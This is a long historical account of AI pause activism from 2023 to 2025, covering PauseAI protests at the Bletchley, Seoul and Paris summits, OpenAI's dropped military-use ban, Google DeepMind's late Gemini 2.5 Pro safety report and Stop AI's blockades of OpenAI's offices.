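The British government held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the Second World War codebreaking site. Political leaders, AI companies and researchers attended, along with "a very few selected representatives from civil society", according to the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19.

PauseAI protested outside the summit on its first day, in the rain. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, described high metal fences, road blocks and police on foot, bicycles and horses. The protesters' placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". Kabir Kumar, a protester, said he wanted his eight-year-old sister to live to be an adult and did not think the world was on track for that. He expected an AI smarter than people to take the resources people need to survive, and doubted that the summit would do enough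 to prevent this. Neither Rowley nor PauseAI gave a headcount, and nobody else seems to have published one.

PauseAI (2023) repeated its demand for an immediate, indefinite pause. It credited Britain for hosting the summit and announcing an AI Safety Institute, but complained that Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had called a pause "premature" and did not expect "hard controls".

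PauseAI thought the government was relying on outdated forecasts. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the predicted arrival of AGI had moved from 2047 to 2026 in eighteen months. Such a large, fast shift is a reason to prepare for an early arrival, but also a reason not to trust the new date much. PauseAI had better evidence of public support. In a YouGov poll for Control AI, another campaign group, 60% of respondents in Britain supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

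At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. According to the Wikipedia article *AI Safety Summit 2023*, the declaration's two aims were "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern" and building policies in each country based on those risks. The governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned the difficulty of keeping such models under control. They had moved a fair way towards the view of the protesters outside that the danger was real.

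The declaration did not adopt the protesters' remedy, and contained no pause, no ban on superintelligence and no binding limit on training. *First AI Safety Summit*, a summary from the British government's AI institute (AISI), records that leaders and companies agreed on the importance of testing. But a developer usually has to train a model before anyone can test it, and PauseAI wanted the rules to apply before training. The third request, to put safety before growth, is harder to judge. The summit was about safety, but it did nothing to slow the companies down, and Sunak said it was "important not to be alarmist."

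Ciaran Martin of Oxford University viewed the summit more favourably than PauseAI did. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that it had moved the world forward on AI safety "for all the carping". Peta Masters, a researcher quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), worried that the leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists. Martin may well be right about the diplomacy, since getting the United States and China to sign the same text on AI risk was an achievement, though not the one PauseAI had asked for.

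The protest at Bletchley Park almost certainly had no effect on the declaration, which governments published the same day. The protests of 21 October came early enough to influence it, but there is no evidence that they did.

### Why protest at a summit

The governments meeting at Bletchley Park could sign the treaty that PauseAI wanted, whereas Meta could only change its own policy. Small groups far from any major lab, such as those in Ottawa and The Hague, could also appeal to their own governments, both of which sent delegates to the summit. Because the date was public well in advance, volunteers in different countries had a common deadline.

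A summit also brings reporters, who may notice a protest outside. New Scientist covered the one at Bletchley Park, according to PauseAI. But a summit does not guarantee attention for protests elsewhere. Elmore told The Inside View that the October protest in San Francisco had attracted less coverage than she expected and seemed less successful than the one at Meta. She thought the link between a protest in a California park and a meeting in another country might have been "too tenuous". The protest outside Meta's office had an obvious opponent and may also have benefited from its novelty, but two events are too few to tell which explanation is right.

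Elmore chose OpenAI's office for her next protest, in February 2024, partly because people would find the complaint easier to understand. PauseAI timed its next two international protests to the summits in Seoul and Paris.

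## OpenAI's military-use change and the Seoul summit, 2024

Elmore's February protest at OpenAI was the first prompted by a specific company decision. Meta had been releasing model weights for months before anyone protested at its office, and the protests at Altman's talks were timed to his itinerary. On 10 January 2024, OpenAI dropped a ban on military uses of its models. Less than five weeks later, protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters asked it to have no military clients.

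### The deleted ban

OpenAI's usage policy lists what customers may not do with ChatGPT and the company's other products. The old version prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others". It still listed developing or using weapons as an example of harm, but no longer listed military and warfare.

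OpenAI did not announce the change, which The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed on 12 January. Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that hardly anyone had noticed it before then. The deletion was part of a larger rewrite that OpenAI said would make the policy clearer and more readable. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, told The Intercept that a principle such as "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp, but would not say whether it ruled out all military use. The policy still barred everyone, including armed forces, from using the models to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems.

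The company soon gave a more specific reason. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to protect the open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on, and it wanted to pursue other "national security use cases". Army Technology quoted a spokesperson as saying it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed such work. The complaint was reasonable, since repairing software is not warfare but DARPA is part of the military. But OpenAI could have solved the problem with an exception for defensive security work. By deleting the whole phrase, it also lifted the ban on all military work between repairing software and building weapons.

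Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, made much the same point to The Intercept. She thought the narrower wording could let OpenAI supply the command systems around a weapon while denying involvement with weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the new policy put legality ahead of safety, because much of warfare is lawful. She expected the errors and biases of language models to make military operations less precise and harm more civilians.

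The change probably had little immediate practical effect. The Intercept conceded that ChatGPT could not fly a drone. It might help the military with tasks like writing code and processing orders, and some American military personnel already seemed to be using it for paperwork. The year before, OpenAI had declined to say whether it would enforce the old ban. After the change, it could openly look for military customers.

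### Outside OpenAI on 12 February

PauseAI US later said in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* that it had done most of the organising. Its partner was No AGI, a group run by Sam Kirchner, who went on to co-found Stop AI. Protesters gathered on a Monday evening as employees were leaving work. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* put the turnout at "dozens". That is consistent with the 25 people at Meta and the 30 to 40 in October, but too vague to show whether the San Francisco protests were growing. PauseAI (2024) also advertised a protest in Britain with no settled location, and it is unclear whether it took place.

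The protesters asked OpenAI to end its relationship with the Pentagon, refuse all military clients, and stop trying to build AGI. They also pleaded with its engineers to quit. Military work and AGI could easily have been the subjects of separate protests, since a company could pursue either without the other.

PauseAI connected the two demands by arguing that nobody could trust OpenAI if it could revise its limits "out of convenience". OpenAI was asking the public to believe that it would handle AGI responsibly under rules it had written itself, but it had just dropped one of those rules without telling anyone. A week later, PauseAI noted, TIME reported that OpenAI would take the Pentagon as a client.

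As another example, Elmore told VentureBeat that Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, but was back within days when the board did so that November. She thought the companies needed external regulation because "self governance is not enough".

This argument does not require showing that ChatGPT is already dangerous, which was the hardest thing for the protesters at Meta to show about Llama. But it supports regulation better than it supports a pause. If the problem is that OpenAI can rewrite its own rules, a legislature could write rules that the company can't change, and development could continue under them. To justify a pause, the protesters also needed their older claim that nobody knows how to make the next systems safe, with or without a regulator. It was also a bit unfair to treat a usage policy as a solemn promise, because its main purpose is to restrict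 customers, though OpenAI would have been in a stronger position if it had announced the change.

The two groups agreed about the Pentagon but not about AGI. Elmore wanted "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe". Kirchner opposed even safe AGI because of what he called the "psychological threat". He said people find meaning in their work and would lose it if AGI did everything for them. OpenAI defines AGI partly by its ability to outperform people at economically valuable work, so Kirchner was objecting to something the company openly aimed for. He preferred research on whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer. That seems unlikely to protect anyone's job, since an employer could presumably copy an emulated brain as easily as any other program.

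In its statement, PauseAI US said it had held the protest to its usual high standards. It vets signs for anything a passer-by could take as a threat, such as images of blood, and a volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the pavement. The partnership did not last. In November 2025, PauseAI added a note to its page saying that Kirchner had attended only for No AGI and had never been a member, volunteer or leader of PauseAI. Elmore recalled a closer connection, telling Fortune "I kicked them out" about Kirchner and his co-founder, who had favoured civil disobedience. The two men may have been involved with PauseAI US without formally joining the international group.

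Around the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of Defense, and protesters picketed its headquarters again that Tuesday (Local News Matters, 2026). The same week, Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* covered the Pentagon's decision to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported that Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation that September.

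### Thirteen countries on 13 May

PauseAI held its second international protest day on Monday 13 May 2024, eight days before the AI summit in Seoul. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, TIME, 2024) counted protests in thirteen countries. PauseAI also gives thirteen and names six: the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (DailyAI, 2024) counted fourteen cities, including New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo. San Francisco also had a protest, so if both totals are right, the United States was the only country with protests in two cities.

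In London, about 20 people gathered outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Michelle Donelan, who headed the department, was about to co-chair the ministers' session of the summit. The protesters chanted "stop the race, it's not safe". Anthony Bailey, who carried a sign comparing the human race to Russian roulette, told Gordon that the systems people could most easily lose control of also had the most potential for profit. He thought companies would naturally build them unless someone dissuaded them.

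Other London protesters talked about harm that AI was already doing. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, had seen demand for her work fall sharply since ChatGPT's release, though she came mainly because she feared what later models might do. Futerman, the Oxford student who had protested at Altman's UCL talk, said in a speech that the companies had shown they could not be trusted, both by the way they treated their workers and by "literally stealing" other people's work to train their models. His argument, like the one about the Pentagon, was that the companies' present conduct was a reason to distrust them with more powerful systems.

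About a dozen people protested outside OpenAI in San Francisco that morning, according to KQED, a local public broadcaster. One sign read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience". Elmore had worried that October's protest in a park had too little to do with a summit in another country. This time the protesters had gathered outside a company that was expected at the Seoul summit, though their signs were mostly addressed to its engineers.

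OpenAI did not respond to KQED's request for comment. During the protest, it presented GPT-4o, a faster version of GPT-4 that could also hold spoken conversations, in a livestream. The timing was probably a coincidence, but it was awkward for a group that wanted nobody to train a model more powerful than GPT-4.

### What the protesters wanted from ministers

PauseAI said it aimed to persuade the few ministers going to Seoul to be "the adults in the room". It wanted the summit's main achievement to be the international AI safety agency it had proposed. DailyAI pointed out that Altman had suggested such an agency himself. Meindertsma appealed to "the 22 people inside that room in Seoul", saying that they alone had the power to stop the race.

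In an early draft of its call for the day, PauseAI (2024) repeated its October requests to policymakers, companies and the summit's guests. It also said that AI destroying humanity was not just possible "but also likely", because average estimates of the probability ranged from 9% to 40%. Those figures are frightening, but they are all below 50%, so by these estimates the catastrophe probably won't happen.

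Press coverage made the demand sound much milder than PauseAI's full proposal, which requires a guarantee of safety before training. Gordon wrote that the protesters would let development continue if companies agreed to thorough safety evaluations. KQED described "a measured pause" and quoted Liron Shapira, a PauseAI spokesperson, asking for "more research and more understanding before we plow ahead". A company can quickly agree to an evaluation, and a model can pass one because the testers didn't look for the right thing.

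Attendance at the summit was falling, which left fewer governments that anyone could persuade there. Brazil had opted out, according to a Reuters report that KQED cited, so the protesters in São Paulo could not have expected much from their own ministers.

### More countries, but not clearly more people

PauseAI protested in roughly twice as many countries and cities as it had in October. Turnout is much harder to compare because only San Francisco has a headcount for both days.

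| | 21 October 2023 | 13 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | Saturday | Monday |
| Countries | 6 | 13 |
| Cities | 7 | 14 |
| San Francisco | 30 to 40 | About 12 |
| London | No figure | About 20 |

San Francisco's turnout fell by more than half from February to May. The most obvious explanation is the time of day. Both protests were on a Monday, but May's was in the morning, when most people are at work, while February's drew "dozens" as people were leaving their offices. The February protest also had a partner organisation and a fresh grievance, so the time of day may not fully explain the drop.

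PauseAI UK says London has consistently hosted larger protests than any other city. If that was true on 13 May, no city had more than about 20 protesters, and all fourteen together had at most about 270. The real total was probably much lower, since there is no reason to think every other city matched London. October's total is unknown, but San Francisco alone had about as many protesters that month as London and San Francisco together had in May. The second protest day may therefore have been no larger than the first, even though it spanned about twice as many countries.

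Protesting in more countries mattered to PauseAI because a treaty needs many governments, and each is more likely to listen to its own citizens. It also showed that people in thirteen countries would organise a protest on the same day for a group barely a year old. But a dozen people in a capital do little to convince a minister that voters care, and PauseAI's numbers were about the same as they had been the previous autumn.

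### What the Seoul summit produced

Britain and South Korea hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* calls it a "mini summit" held partly online. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration, affirming "their common dedication" to international cooperation on AI. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes the text and signatories. The United States and Britain signed, but Brazil and Norway, where PauseAI had also protested, did not.

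The next day, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out the limits of acceptable risk, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Governments also promised to support further editions of an international scientific report on AI safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Bengio led that work, and the 2026 safety report grew out of it. The summit produced neither a pause nor the agency that PauseAI had asked for.

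The summit's most concrete result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed. The UK government announced them on the first day in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (including DeepMind), Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The group was unusually broad, with Chinese and Emirati companies alongside the American labs. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

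Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which sets out how a framework should work. A company first sets the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable, for example when a model could give an amateur serious help in making a biological weapon. It then checks how close its models are to that threshold and adds safeguards to keep them below it. It may develop and deploy a model further only if it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, it must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

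On paper, this last promise was close to what the protesters wanted. Sixteen companies had agreed to stop in some circumstances, during development as well as just before release. But they would stop only if they themselves found the danger too great, while PauseAI wants development to stop until someone shows that it is safe. Each company also chose its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and decided for itself whether it had crossed them. If one company stopped, nothing required its rivals to do the same, a problem PauseAI's treaty and the later conditional pause were meant to solve.

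Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany a voluntary commitment. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was glad that so many companies had agreed to define "red lines". This required little new work for some of them, and Anna Makanju of OpenAI noted that her company had adopted a framework of this kind the year before. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* eventually listed published frameworks from all five leading labs and several other signatories.

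There is no sign that the protests of 13 May influenced the commitments. Governments and sixteen companies on three continents had presumably agreed on most of the wording by then. The commitments were still useful to the protesters, who now had something specific to hold the companies to.

The promises about openness proved the most useful. Companies agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They also agreed to be open about how they were carrying out their frameworks, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. And they would explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments and academics helped assess a model's risks. A company that involved no outsiders could apparently still keep this last promise, but it had to disclose that none had taken part.

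The text set a deadline for the frameworks but none for reports on individual models, so whether a late report broke the commitments was open to dispute. In 2025, PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of a breach. Since the commitments were voluntary and came with no penalties, public embarrassment was the main way to enforce them.

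## The Paris summit and Google DeepMind's missing safety report, February to August 2025

The third AI summit met at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. PauseAI had demonstrated before the first two, and it now called protests around the world for 7 to 11 February. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* listed 18 cities in 16 countries, including three cities in Norway, although Zürich and Milan still lacked details. The list included Kinshasa, Brazzaville and N'Djamena but not San Francisco, where people had turned out on both earlier protest days.

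### A summit with little room for safety

The French organisers had built their programme around themes such as jobs, culture, public trust in AI and global governance. PauseAI complained that this left very little time for safety. *International Paris AI Summit Protest*, Baird and Miller's event page for London, was angrier. It said the French government had "caved to lobbying pressure" and was refusing to discuss the threat of extinction.

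They offered no evidence of the lobbying, but people outside the movement agreed with them about the agenda. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, noted in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the programme left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. Axios (2025), in *“Don't miss out” replaces “doom is nigh” at Paris' AI summit*, found that the event mostly celebrated AI's benefits, unlike the previous two summits. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

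France also wanted investors, and it came away with commitments to invest more than €109 billion in AI. Britain had capped its summit at 100 people, while the French one had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The larger size helped attract money but made it harder to agree on anything difficult.

PauseAI asked the delegates to make safety the summit's focus, to work on treaties against serious and existential risks, and to plan international bodies that could enforce them. *'Most Dangerous Technology Ever'* (Swan, 2025) reports that the Melbourne protesters repeated an older and more specific PauseAI demand, a treaty against training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Joep Meindertsma told Swan that if the organisers ignored safety, "we won't get any meaningful international regulations".

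Africanews (2025) reported that a small group gathered at the Place de la Bastille in Paris on the summit's first day. Maxime Fournes, who led the group and later became chief executive of PauseAI's international organisation, called for a treaty between the United States and China. He said the protesters opposed "the people who are creating these weapons of mass destruction" and were not telling anyone to stop using AI.

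PauseAI's protesters competed with other groups for attention. Africanews covered their protest together with what seems to have been a separate one by Beyond Fossil Fuels, a climate campaign whose members carried black heart-shaped balloons to mock the tech industry's love of fossil fuels. Less than a kilometre from the Grand Palais, trade unions held a "counter-summit" about the effects of AI on jobs, schools and public services. VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* covered it at length. Union members could describe what AI had already done to their work, while PauseAI was still mostly warning about systems that did not exist yet.

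### Twenty people in Parliament Square

PauseAI later described these protests as larger than those of May 2024 and named Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as new participants. Kenya was not among the 16 countries on the original list, so the plan had evidently changed again. The protests probably did take place in more countries than the year before, when there were 13. It is unknown whether more people took part, and the few available figures are small. In Melbourne, a dozen people had registered by the day before, and PauseAI's event page, *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia*, lists 13 people who "went", though such pages often just relabel the registrations afterwards.

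Around 20 people met in Parliament Square, London, on Sunday 9 February, according to Valentine Jones. Joseph Miller, who co-hosted the protest, said governments were "racing ahead with no consent from society". He wanted Britain to lead on safety because it had the largest government AI safety institute in the world. Prime Minister Keir Starmer did not attend the Paris summit.

Miller considers this turnout an anomaly. He later said that he had been busy and had put far less work into organising this protest than into others, and that attendance always depends strongly on that work. But reporters had also put London's May 2024 protest at about 20 people, even though it fell on a working Monday, so press counts show no drop between the two. Miller may have been comparing February with a better-attended protest in between, since the group's largest by then had drawn somewhat under 50.

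His explanation is believable. It also means that the turnout of 20 depended as much on one organiser's schedule as on public concern, so a bigger crowd later would not necessarily show that concern had grown.

### The declaration that Washington and London refused

The summit ended with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) counts 60 countries as signatories, while CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs. The United States and Britain refused to sign (The Guardian, reproduced in part in Coste, *AI Action Summit*, 2025). In his first foreign speech in office, Vice President JD Vance told the Europeans that America would dominate AI.

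The signatories pledged to ensure that AI is "safe, secure and trustworthy" but did not say how. In *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of university seminar slides, Knott observes that the statement contains nothing concrete about AI risks and does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park.

PauseAI had got nothing it asked for. The American refusal to sign was the bigger setback, because any treaty of the kind Fournes wanted would need the United States. Britain's refusal is harder to interpret. The London protesters had asked their government to "do better than their French counterparts". Britain didn't do that, since it proposed no pause or treaty of its own, but its refusal did no obvious harm because the statement barely touched on safety.

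The Bletchley Park and Seoul summits had at least produced texts that protesters could quote. After the Paris summit, PauseAI UK returned to the Seoul text and looked for a company that had not kept to it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model. In Seoul ten months earlier, Google had promised to report publicly on what its models could do and to explain whether outsiders, such as governments, had helped assess their risks.

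Google said the release was only "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had already done its safety tests. She said it released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish the card once this model was ready for production. But Google had offered the model to all of its free users days earlier, as TIME pointed out, making it available to hundreds of millions of people.

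Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported the omission on 9 April. Google published a model card a week later, 22 days after the model's release. Sources give its length as six or eight pages, with only a brief section on safety. One AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them, and neither did further technical reports published by the end of June.

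PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a dated timeline of the affair, accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of its Seoul commitments by reporting late. This qualification was fair, because the Seoul text set no deadline for reports on individual models. PauseAI made a stronger accusation about outside testers, arguing that Google had "explicitly violated" the commitments by not stating whether governments were involved, even after reporters asked.

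This second accusation is much stronger. Even a statement that no government had tested the model would apparently have been enough, but Google chose not to answer.

In late August, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, which had been founded under a different name at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had also tested the model, but the institute had received it only after the public release.

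Late access was not in itself a breach. Companies had agreed in Seoul to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which left the decision to them. PauseAI's main protest page described this correctly, but its sign-up page overstated it as a pledge to test models with independent evaluators "before release". Even so, testing is much less useful after release. If the institute had found something alarming in April, it could not have advised Google to wait, because the model was already public.

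Other companies' safety reporting also fell short. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late, the same delay as Google's, and published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one, and xAI had not released a safety report for Grok 4 by the end of August. Miller told TIME that his small group of volunteers was also worried about the other companies, but had picked Google because DeepMind's London headquarters was close by.

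### PauseCon and the mock trial

Early in 2025, Miller began spending most of his time on PauseAI UK. That June he and his colleagues held PauseCon in London, PauseAI's first conference for its volunteers. Around 60 people from several countries attended and trained as organisers and communicators. The speakers included Connor Leahy, David Krueger and Kat Woods, all well known in AI safety, and Rob Miles, who had carried the "Careful Now" sign outside Meta in 2023.

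PauseAI UK deliberately pairs conferences with protests. People sign up more readily for a conference than for a demonstration, and the organisers can then ask them to register for a protest held around the same time. Volunteers who had already travelled to London could join an afternoon protest in King's Cross with little extra effort.

Ella Hughes organised the protest, which took place on Monday 30 June outside Google DeepMind's office in Handyside Street. She had come to PauseAI from trade union work and was its first full-time employee, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. The protesters staged a mock trial, Loubser reported in the local paper (*Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*). A trial suited the occasion because the protesters were, for once, accusing a company of something it had already done, and they had a written promise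 and a list of dates as evidence.

PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) set out what Google should do:

- accept that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models
- state, for each model, which government agencies and other outsiders tested it, and exactly when

PauseAI still wanted a moratorium, but described it as its "ultimate goal". Google could have met all these requests without slowing its research. PauseAI also admitted that existing models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, which it had struggled to say clearly during the protest outside Meta. It argued that if companies can ignore their commitments while the risks are low, nobody will be able to hold them to any when the risks are high and competition is fiercer. This argument has some merit, although a company that publishes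 its reports on time while doing so is easy might still stop once it becomes a serious disadvantage.

The protesters themselves raised broader concerns. Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia and lobbies Congress about AI, told Loubser that without regulation it would "turn out bad", meaning that everyone would die. He wanted AI companies to face the same regulation as "a meat packer or a hairdresser". Hughes said law graduates in Germany were struggling to find work because firms used AI for entry-level tasks. She called it "a cross-class issue". Tom Bibby, who handled PauseAI's communications, said he did not want people to be frightened, but that they should be very frightened if nobody acted.

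Google DeepMind responded that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely to benefit society" and that it continued to "evolve" its testing and reporting. It did not say which governments had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

About 60 people probably took part in the protest. This is the only specific count from the weeks that followed. Eight months later, Transformer wrote that the protest had attracted "just a few dozen people", which may suggest a lower number but is compatible with 60, particularly in an article comparing it with a crowd of 300. The higher figures reflect expected attendance. PauseAI promised "more than 100 attendees" in advance, and the sign-up page listed 100 people as "going". If 60 people came, about four in ten of those who registered did not attend, or more if anyone came without registering.

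If 60 people came, the protest was PauseAI's largest in a single place, as the group said, and about three times the size of February's in London. But the conference had also brought together about 60 volunteers. Nobody seems to have recorded how many of them went on to Handyside Street, but if most did, they could have been most of the crowd. The February protest had no conference attached and was not aimed at one company, and Miller spent little time on it. Any of these differences could explain the increase from 20 to 60, so it is poor evidence that three times as many Londoners had become worried about AI.

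There is no record of DeepMind replying to the two people who handed out brownies there in 2023. Its press office did respond, with one paragraph, to the sixty people who protested with a specific grievance, and their requests also spread beyond the company.

### Sixty-three politicians

On 29 August, PauseAI UK (2025) published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, about the company's "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK volunteers had emailed their members of Parliament to ask them to sign. TIME and Nolan reported that 60 parliamentarians had signed, and PauseAI UK later gave the number as 63.

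The letter's signatories came from across the political spectrum and included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary; Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP; Ben Lake, of the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru; and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner in the House of Lords. Browne warned of "a dangerous race" if companies like Google treated the commitments as optional.

The signatories wrote that the "experimental" label did not "absolve Google of its safety obligations" for a model the public could use. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that sells a vehicle and asks the public for feedback when the brakes fail. The comparison is a little unfair, since Google said it had tested the model before release and had only not published the results. But it fits the complaint about the label, because Google had justified the missing report by saying it was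 still gathering feedback.

The letter repeated the protesters' requests from two months earlier almost word for word, and none of them was for a pause. This is surely why so many politicians could sign, since a Conservative backbencher can ask a company to keep its promises without taking any view on human extinction. The letter shows that PauseAI UK could win mainstream support for transparency, but it shows very little about support for a pause, the group's main demand.

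Google replied that it was "fulfilling" its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". Further detail that Google gave TIME showed that the institute had not checked the model before its public release, although the reply alone suggested that it had. This disclosure was the campaign's clearest result. Google had not answered an earlier press question on the subject, but it now named the institute and three private testers, which partly met the last of the protesters' requests. TIME's reporter presumably deserves much of the credit, but the letter gave him a reason to ask.

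Miller told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that it was time for "real regulation". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 Britain had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI to stay closer to the Trump administration. By November PauseAI was telling its members that an AI bill might not take effect until at least 2027.

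Most of the 63 politicians who signed the letter did not become active allies. When PauseAI UK held a screening in Parliament that October of Michaël Trazzi's documentary about a vetoed Californian AI safety bill, about two MPs, one member of the Lords and a few staff attended. In December, however, several of the MPs who had signed spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed, and at least three of the speakers seem to have used notes the group had written for them. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment that PauseAI UK had drafted for a cyber security bill.

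### Early access to Gemini 3 Pro

A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the AI Security Institute access to its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, before releasing it. Miller has cited this in accounts of what his group has achieved, though he does not say that the letter caused it.

He is right to be careful. Nolan and Kahn had reported in April that earlier Gemini models went to the institute for testing, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been a lapse in a hurried spring, after which Google returned to its usual practice. Journalists had also been criticising the company for months before any politician signed the letter. Google doesn't seem to have publicly connected the two events, and one letter followed by one model isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. It's quite possible that the 63 signatures made somebody at Google more careful about the next release, but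 the institute might have received the model early anyway.

In 2023 an opponent of blockading OpenAI's office worried that such action would turn a lab's staff against safety work. The sequence of events at Google counts against that fear. PauseAI UK's campaign was far gentler than a blockade, but it publicly accused Google of breaking its word, and Google later cooperated more closely with the government's testers than it had in March.

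## Hunger strikes and blockades, 2024 to December 2025

Volunteers could support PauseAI UK's 2025 campaign against Google by giving an afternoon or sending an email. By then, a few activists in San Francisco had chained OpenAI's doors shut and been arrested. In September 2025, one of them began a 30-day hunger strike.

### Stop AI at OpenAI's doors

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and founded Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to break the law peacefully, which PauseAI doesn't allow. Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician, had run No AGI, the group that helped PauseAI US organise the February 2024 protest at OpenAI. Reichstadter had a longer record of protest. In 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, according to UnHerd. He later left two teenage children in Miami to campaign against AI in California.

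Most members of the new group had once lived together in a house in West Oakland, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. City Journal, which is hostile to the group, says the group's regular protests began in April 2024. Members chanted "Stop AI or we're all gonna die".

In a press release for a protest at OpenAI in July 2025, Stop AI (2025) demanded that governments permanently ban AGI and shut down every project working towards it, including OpenAI. The group argued that developers must prove their systems are absolutely safe because nobody can undo extinction. It said that no experiment can show that a system smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever, so such a system should never be built.

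No technology could pass that test, because no experiment lasts forever. The argument works only for someone who thinks that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything AGI might offer. PauseAI's position is easier to defend, because it would let development resume if someone showed that it was safe. In practice, though, the two demands might have the same result.

Stop AI also claimed to exercise "the will of the people", citing a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. The poll is decent evidence of support for regulation, but not necessarily of support for activists locking an office.

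The group blocked OpenAI's doors several times between October 2024 and February 2025. Police arrested several members over those months, though the total number of arrests is unclear. The best-documented blockade took place on Saturday 22 February. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn, "We're gonna lock the doors now to this company." Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the front door handles, and he and others sat down in front.

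OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*. The protesters refused, so the police detained several of them and cut the chain.

KQED noted that the office was closed that day, so the blockade can hardly have slowed OpenAI's research. A group this small could not have kept the doors shut for long on a working day either. But it could attract attention and get its members into court, where they hoped a jury would hear about the risk of extinction.

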